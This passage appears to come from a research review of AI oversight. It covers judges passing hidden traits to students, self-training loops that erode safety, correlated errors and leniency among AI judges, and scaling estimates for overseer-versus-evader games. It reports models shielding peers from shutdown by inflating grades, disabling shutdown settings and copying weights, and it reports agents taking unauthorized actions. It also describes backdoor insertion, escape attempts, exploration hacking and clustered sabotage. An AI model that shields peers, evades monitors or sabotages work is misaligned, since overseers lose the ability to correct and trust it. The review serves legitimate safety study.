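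Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score instead. Their students had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 80 steps on invented words or numbers. A trait passed from judge to student in 17 of the 46 settings Kim and Choi could test. The shifts were small. Students whose judges preferred different animals differed by about 2% to 18% in the relative probability they gave to the two animals' names. The animals they named changed in only two settings. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers shifted some students' descriptions of themselves in the same direction, by up to one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model.

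The score in this experiment was also unusual because it measured how likely the judge would have been to write the same text, whereas most AI judges grade answers for quality. The experiment shows that a judge's incidental preferences can pass to a student through scores alone, but it doesn't show that they would grow over several generations or matter in a large model.

### Models and agents that become less safe

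Safety can also decline when the model starts out safe and nobody gives it a harmful trait. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer 20 harmful requests with a harmless remark attached, such as "Excellent". They then trained it to give the same answers without the remark, and used the updated model as the teacher for the next step. At the start, the models answered all 20 requests safely or refused them.

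After repeated training with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31%. Phi-4 14B's compliance rose from 26% to 94%. The remark "I like Owls" also made both models much less safe, but "Do not help with my request" did not. Even a simulated user who politely praised the model's refusals raised Qwen's compliance, to as much as 64%. The models remained as good at mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

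Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on those words. The effect was stronger in larger models, probably because they respond more to added context. Among Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance rose most in the largest, by 64 percentage points.

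These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the stage of training when the model was most harmful. The decline occurred with harmless prompts that the researchers selected to cause it, but not with randomly chosen ones. No judge or safety test decided which version continued to the next step. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of loop can go badly wrong, but not how often a developer who tests each version would run into the problem.

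Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that safety declined in systems designed to become more capable. Some of their models trained themselves by inventing and solving programming tasks, and all of these became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two runs that the researchers followed for 200 steps. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Some of the models were base models without a chatbot's safety training, so their results are weak evidence about finished products. But a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had been through such training also became less safe.

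Agents can become less safe even if their weights stay the same. An agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder summarized what it had learned from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In a simulation with a customer-service agent, safety held steady for 50 rounds and then collapsed. The agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

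*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues from theory that a group of AI agents cannot keep its safety constant if it continues to learn only from its own interactions. These experiments fit that argument but do not show that decline is inevitable, because the loops ran without an outside safety check between rounds.

### Keeping a loop sound

The best-tested safeguard is to train on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhou's model became slightly more accurate when it was rewarded for correct answers, and the judge was no easier to fool afterwards. But such a check guards only against the failures it measures. Shao's self-training models became less safe even though they practised on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether a solution works.

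Developers can test safety separately after each round. In *ReSI* (2026), a new version of a model becomes the starting point for the next round only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The tests stay fixed while the model changes. They also have to stay outside the model's control. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that when a system writes its own tests, they can favour a revised version that does worse on protected tests. Even fixed tests could become less useful over many rounds if selection favours versions that happen to do well on them.

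A judge from outside the loop is not enough by itself. Zhou's model learned to satisfy judges from other families, and the Llama model in the Meta study fooled GPT-4.1 without training against it. An outside judge seems to reduce subliminal transfer, since Kim and Choi detected none with judges from another family. Outside judges would help more with hidden traits than with convincing wrong answers.

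Fresh human data could correct a bias that the model and its AI judges share. *RSI Arena* (2026) sets up a test of this. Each AI agent receives 213 to 276 human votes comparing its model's answers with another model's. It then has 72 hours, 500 GPU-hours and $150 of API credit to improve the model before people judge it again. But models can also learn to mislead people, as Wen and colleagues showed with computer programs. None of the studies of declining safety tried fresh human data as a remedy.

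An opponent can also help, at least within one training run, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Those runs did not pass the trained model on to a new generation with its own judge, so they don't show whether a critic would still find the errors after several generations descended from the same model.

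## Measurements of shared errors and collusion among models

A second model can catch an error only if it does not make the same error. Juries of AI judges and outside judges in a self-training loop both depend on this. Researchers have measured how often different models fail on the same cases and, more recently, whether models treat one another leniently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. Suppose the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and, for equally accurate models, 1 if they always fail on the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

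p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. With a correlation of 1, the full 10% do, and the second model catches nothing the first missed. The overseer can't tell a shared error from a correct judgment, because the models agree in both cases.

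### CAPA, a measure of overlapping mistakes

Counting how often two models agree does not show how similar their mistakes are, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

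Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options.

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓). Their expected agreement is therefore 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

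CAPA avoids two problems with an older measure, error consistency. Error consistency treated two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignored confidence, so a model that gave option A a 51% chance could count as disagreeing with one that gave it 49%.

### Judges and the models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. The researchers used the same models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions to calculate CAPA and measure each model's accuracy.

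Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

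Shared errors could explain this without favouritism. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct whoever wrote it, and similar models give that answer more often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading others. As this explanation predicts, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. The underrating matters most for scalable oversight, where the judge is usually the weaker model.

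Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model tended to improve more when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

### Shared mistakes in more capable models

Goel and colleagues tested whether errors overlap more among more capable models. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

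Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a larger collection of models. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

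These comparisons with chance probably exaggerate the overlap, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also look like an error shared by every good model, and such mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

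Newer models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for AI judges. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

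Gorbett's formula implies that, with these average figures, two of the stronger judges would both be wrong on about 5% of cases, compared with 16% for two of the weaker ones. But the second strong judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, and so catch a smaller share of them than a second weaker judge, which would repeat 47%.

### How much a jury adds

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use a standard formula to explain why voting can disappoint. Suppose that K judges each err with probability e, and that the average correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Then

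variance = e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

The variance measures how much the share of judges who are wrong changes from one case to the next. When it is low, the mistaken judges are usually a minority that the others can outvote, but when it is high, the judges tend to be right or wrong together.

If a judge errs 10% of the time, the variance of its error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Averaging three such judges reduces the variance to 0.03 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.078 if the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

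The vote's error rate depends on how the judges' errors overlap, not only on the variance. If each of the three judges is wrong 10% of the time, and they always give the same verdict on 80% of cases and err independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their majority is then wrong 8.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they were fully independent.

Dividing a single judge's variance by the jury's gives the number of independent judges the jury is equivalent to, K / [1 + (K − 1)r]. This is 3 for the independent jury and 1.15 for the correlated one. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/r.

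Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were right. They formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other nine juries did worse, the lowest scoring 88.82%. When three judges discussed an answer before voting, they also did no better than the best of them alone. The judges were given the reference answers, so the study shows little about juries that must work out the right answer themselves.

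Two other studies tested larger models without that help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models legal questions.

| Panel | Worth how many independent judges | Majority vote | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
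| Laddha, best jury of three | not given | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kohli, nine judges, MNLI questions | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, nine judges, SNLI questions | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | not given | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Hossain, GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | about 93% |

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the vote was often wrong. On Kohli's MNLI questions, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the questions are ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

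Comparing a panel with its best member is also a little unfair, because a developer needs labelled examples to identify that member. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a developer who picked one at random would usually have done worse than the panel.

Even the best way of combining answers can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of questions. A statistical model that accounted for correlations between the models had predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of the questions.

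### Judges that prefer familiar text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Self-preference differs greatly between models. In tests reported in *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges' scores, and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

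A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for answer quality in a study of 9,312 judgments by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. No judge scored its own text, but some scored text by another model from the same family. A simple comparison made the Qwen judge look strongly biased towards its family and the Yi judge almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. The researchers therefore compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with that from the other three. All four judges favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

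Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from related models. The judges could predict that text more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. The order of the answers mattered far more, since swapping it changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Judging every pair in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, cancels out the order bias but not a preference for related models.

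### Leniency without any sign of a plan

A model can approve another model's faulty work without colluding, either because it makes the same errors or because the text is familiar to it. It may also be role-playing a loyal colleague because the scenario suggests it. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they treat the approval as evidence of collusion.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate their own actions more leniently. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code changes and actions on a computer. In the control condition, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had submitted. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same conversation where the model appeared to have just taken it.

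The models were more lenient in the original conversation than in a new one. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In the new conversation, the model rated working code higher than faulty code 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the new conversation and 0 in the original one.

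Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so loyalty to copies of itself is an unlikely explanation of the bias. Because the bias was weaker when another model or a person had produced the action, tests that use prepared examples can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges soften their verdicts to protect the model they are grading. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The control set mentioned no consequences. Each of the others added a sentence warning that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or promising that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The table shows the share of 150 subtly harmful answers that each judge flagged as unsafe.

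| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three judges became more lenient. If they were protecting the graded model, they should have been most lenient under the threat of shutdown, but none was. Two were most lenient when high scores would release the model to the public, which ought to make a careful judge stricter. The experiment also lacked a control in which the extra sentence was irrelevant. The results show that information about the stakes affects judges' scores, but do not show that judges protect other models.

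### Shielding another model

Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes act to prevent another model's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* describes an independent attempt to repeat their experiments with five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model had to grade another AI agent or manage the server that stored that agent's weights. In one task, the other agent's company had lost money all year, so the rules required a grade of C, which would trigger the agent's shutdown. In another, the model had to move only recent files off a server that was due to be shut down, which meant leaving the other agent's weights behind.

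The researchers did not tell the models to protect the other agent. They varied only the record of how well the two had worked together, giving the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Some models inflated the other agent's grades, turned off its shutdown setting or copied its weights to safety, and in most scenarios they did so more often for a trusted partner. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but Gemini's differed by more than 20 points. The researchers conclude that they confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

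The most informative control replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, people received about as much protection as AI agents did. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but the protection would still be a problem for an overseer who needs honest grades.

The behaviour looks more deliberate than the leniency of Gupta's judges. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke the rules, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. But a story about a trusted colleague facing shutdown could lead a model to role-play, and the trust scores make the relationship obvious. The model also acted alone, with no promise of anything in return. Some Claude models openly refused to take part on the grounds that the shutdown was wrong, which at least alerts the overseer to the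 problem.

### Coordination without instructions

Collusion in the stronger sense requires at least two models to act together. *Colosseum* (2026) tests this with groups of agents that share a task. In one condition, the researchers gave two of the agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared them with agents that had no private channel. The channel changed both what the agents did and how collusive another AI model judged their messages to be. But the agents were supposed to cooperate with the whole group, and none was responsible for checking another, so the test is closer to Drexler's warning about open communication than to a critic colluding with a proposer.

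The replication on peer preservation also mentions an incident outside the laboratory in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents built a message board and took unauthorized actions to help one another. This is stronger evidence than any role-play that agents can coordinate without instructions, but it does not show that a model assigned to monitor another would collude with it.

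### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common suggestion is to use models from different developers. This reduces the preference for related models that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it reduces shared errors much less. Gorbett and colleagues compared same-family pairs of models with mixed-family pairs, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Hossain's tests, errors by strong judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as errors by three Gemini models (0.40).

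The formula for two models helps explain this. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate to 5% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%. A developer may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

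Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. In Hossain's tests, errors by the strongest models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety judgments where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel outperformed them, 71.3% to 68.0%.

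Different training data might help more, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Hossain and colleagues found that changing only the random seed used in training made little difference. Two Qwen judges that differed only in seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough either.

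Developers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

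Of the remedies for leniency, restricting what the checker knows has the best direct evidence. Moving the review to a new conversation takes little effort and largely removed the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. Developers could also withhold the consequences of a grade and any record of past cooperation, since both affected verdicts in the other experiments. None of these steps would correct an error that the models share. A more capable model might also infer what it hasn't been told, which is Yudkowsky's objection to relying on conditions like Drexler's.

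None of these experiments rewarded a model for reporting another's misconduct. The closest evidence comes from debate training, where Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding but also attacked correct solutions. Rewarding only reports that a reliable check confirms, as in *RLAC*, would discourage false accusations. But if the check is another AI model that shares the error, it will reject an honest report and penalize the model that made it.

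## Estimates of whether oversight keeps up with stronger systems

A checker that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and nobody can test it on systems that don't exist yet. But researchers can measure how the contest between an overseer and the model it oversees changes across existing models, and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the first serious attempt at this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They wanted numbers because regulators set numerical limits on the failure of aircraft and nuclear reactors, while most guarantees about AI oversight had been qualitative.

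They had 14 language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight. The models played both sides, and the researchers rated them separately as overseers and as evaders on the Elo scale used for chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and the evader's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%.

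The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating at a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, rise in a straight line, and then flatten again once the model played perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

### Four games between overseer and evader

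In Mafia, villagers talk and vote to find a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, an evader alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one input the evader chose, and a reviewer looks for the backdoor. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

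| Game | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Evader's rating as general capability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the evader's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | roughly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives extrapolated rates for an evader whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, with intermediate overseers wherever they would help. The rates fall further as the gap widens, and the researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts them close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

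Debate is an exception because its success rate levels off near 50%, which a judge could match by tossing a coin. At 51.7%, the judge is therefore barely useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* correctly cites debate's rate as the highest of the four games, but the rates are not directly comparable, because a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

The low figure for Wargames probably has a different cause. The evader's rating hardly rose with capability, so the game must already have been hard for weak overseers.

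### When smaller steps help

In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The steps can be small, but every one must succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying together the probabilities of success at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and that a model's ratings as overseer and as evader both rise by one point for each point of general capability. If the overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally capable evader, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

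[1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

The table compares an even game (A = 0) with one that favours the overseer (A = 400).

| Steps | Even game, each step | Even game, whole chain | Game favouring the overseer, each step | Game favouring the overseer, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 0.3% | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 36.0% | 0.03% | 84.9% | 27.0% |

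In the even game, smaller steps lower the chance of success, because every overseer is still more likely to lose than to win and each added step is another chance to fail. In the game that favours the overseer, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but eight steps are too many. Engels and colleagues show that even when the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best step length is about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

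A 33% chance of success is far too low for safety. For the four-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.75% of the time, which requires a lead of about 1,040 points. Dividing the gap into smaller steps can't produce a lead that large in either game. Developers would need a kind of oversight that strongly favours the overseer from the start.

How fast each rating rises also matters. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers improve faster than evaders, so later steps are easier and the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers start with an advantage but evaders improve faster. Two steps are best there for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for wider gaps.

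Engels and colleagues also consider repeating the process for each new generation of AI. If each repetition had a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, people would have about a 50% chance of still being in control after 14 generations.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The models' general ratings ranged from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o. The researchers could therefore test gaps of at most 274 points, so even the 400-point gap was beyond what they could test. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data.

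This assumption is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. Stronger models won more often because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the reviewer. The advantage from writing working backdoors more often should disappear once models can nearly always write one, and today's models, which are much better at programming, may already have reached that point. They may also have become better at hiding backdoors, which an experiment on models from early 2025 could not show.

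Wargames may measure storytelling more than the ability to escape, because the models were playing a role and the narrator decided what happened. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma. Strong and weak evaders used much the same strategies, which may be why the strong ones won no more often.

The debate results are based on 20 questions from each of four datasets. Judges improved with capability on three of the datasets but hardly at all on the fourth, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The debaters also simply exchanged speeches, rather than following the protocols that theorists have proved let a judge read very little.

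The finding that villagers in Mafia improve faster than killers is encouraging, but it is about how fast they improve, not how well they play. *WOLF* (2025) describes earlier studies of similar games in which models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. Both findings can be true if detection started far behind deception.

A single scale of general capability also leaves out differences that matter for oversight. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. If a developer trained a model specifically to oversee others, its general rating would understate how well it oversees. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents deceive, found that the relation between capability and deception depends on the task. When the test encouraged deception, stronger models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools, but slightly more in coding.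 Claude models also deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. These results don't measure how well models hide their deception, which an overseer also has to cope with.

The calculation also treats each step as a single game, which could make the estimates too low or too high. Training combines thousands of verdicts, so even a poor judge can push a model in the right direction, as the weakened judge did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and the estimates may then be too low. But they may be too high for an AI system trying to escape, because it may get thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed.

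Finally, multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, for better or worse. If the four steps in the example shared one weakness and always failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%, because one failure is enough to break the chain and the other three would add no further risk. Dependence lowers the chance of success when an overseer misses a subtle flaw in the next model, and that model is then a worse overseer than its rating suggests.

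A backup overseer is less useful if it shares the main overseer's weaknesses, just as a jury of similar models is less useful if its members share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) extends this concern to whole alignment methods, including debate, because developers who combine several methods need to know whether one problem could make them all fail.

The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The finding more likely to hold is that nested oversight works only if each overseer has a large advantage over the system it supervises, and small steps help only where such an advantage exists.

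### Judges that go out of date

A judge can also fall behind because developers trained it on the answers of older models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided models into an older, weaker group, which correctly answered 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which correctly answered 42% to 50%. They trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods for each. They then gave each judge pairs of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and asked it to pick the better one.

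All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the stronger models' questions being harder. The researchers could use a question only if a model had given both right and wrong answers to it, which removed many hard questions from the weak models' set and many easy ones from the strong models' set.

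Comparing judges on the same test answers avoids this problem. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on older ones. Retraining did little harm to accuracy on the older answers, where the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges. Developers also needn't train a new judge from scratch. When the researchers continued training the largest old judge on newer answers, its drop in accuracy from old to new answers shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8.

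Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. Nearly all of them did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same group of models.

These declines are modest, and regular retraining would reverse much of the damage from newer answers. But retraining a judge requires questions with known correct answers, which Singh and colleagues had. In nested oversight, each judge would need fresh labels for a more capable model's work, on new questions that people might be unable to answer. The study also tested only fairly small models trained specifically as judges, so it doesn't show how quickly a large general-purpose model would become outdated as a judge.

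### From a good game to an honest system

Another way to estimate whether oversight will hold is to write out everything that would have to be true for it to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The paper assumes that the agent is only slightly more capable than people. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset.

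Their argument has four claims:

1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the game about as well as possible, so it is close to an equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

"Honest" here means giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues don't try to show that the agent has good motives, and they even assume its remaining errors are as harmful as possible.

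The first claim depends on training having converged. A developer can see when the rewards stop rising, but training may only be stuck. The debaters might have settled into habits that neither can improve by small changes, even though a very different strategy would do better. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, the deliberate avoidance of strategies that training would otherwise reinforce. For instance, a critic might never raise a certain type of objection, to keep people from learning about it.

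A developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One suggested test is to freeze the proposer and keep training its opponent. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well already. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) and debate experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since provided evidence that models can fail to explore the behaviour that training should reward.

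The second claim concerns the debate game itself. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate in which the debaters raise every possible argument and people judge every branch. The real debate follows only one branch, so the developer has to show that it would reach the same answer as the exhaustive debate, and that this answer would usually be right. Obfuscated arguments could lead the real debate to a different answer, and prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent them. The exhaustive debate could itself be wrong because people make systematic errors, or because experts recognize some truths from experience but can't prove them step by step. These truths may include much of what researchers call good taste in choosing projects. A dishonest debater might also use one word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice.

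Continued training addresses the risk that a model behaves well in training and worse after release. The developer would use debates to evaluate every action the model takes and would regularly retrain it on the results, so a model that changed its behaviour after release would face the same incentives as before. A separate copy of the model, trained as a checker, would also debate each finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

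### Tolerating rare errors

The fourth claim works only where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. The agent then averages one bad action per run. If bad actions occur independently, a run has about a one-in-ten-million chance of containing ten.

But an agent trying to sabotage research would concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, yet it would succeed in one run out of ten. The developer therefore has to show both that the average is low and that errors can't cluster. Frequent retraining could help by catching a cluster early. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building up a plan over several runs, although Buhl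 and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

The evidence for the four claims is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays well | In Kenton's mathematics runs, both roles improved and then levelled off | A guarantee about exploration, and a successful trial of prover-estimator training |
| Good play means correct answers | Theorems about ideal judges, and higher accuracy after debate training in mathematics | Evidence that human judgments are good enough, and results on tasks without an answer key |
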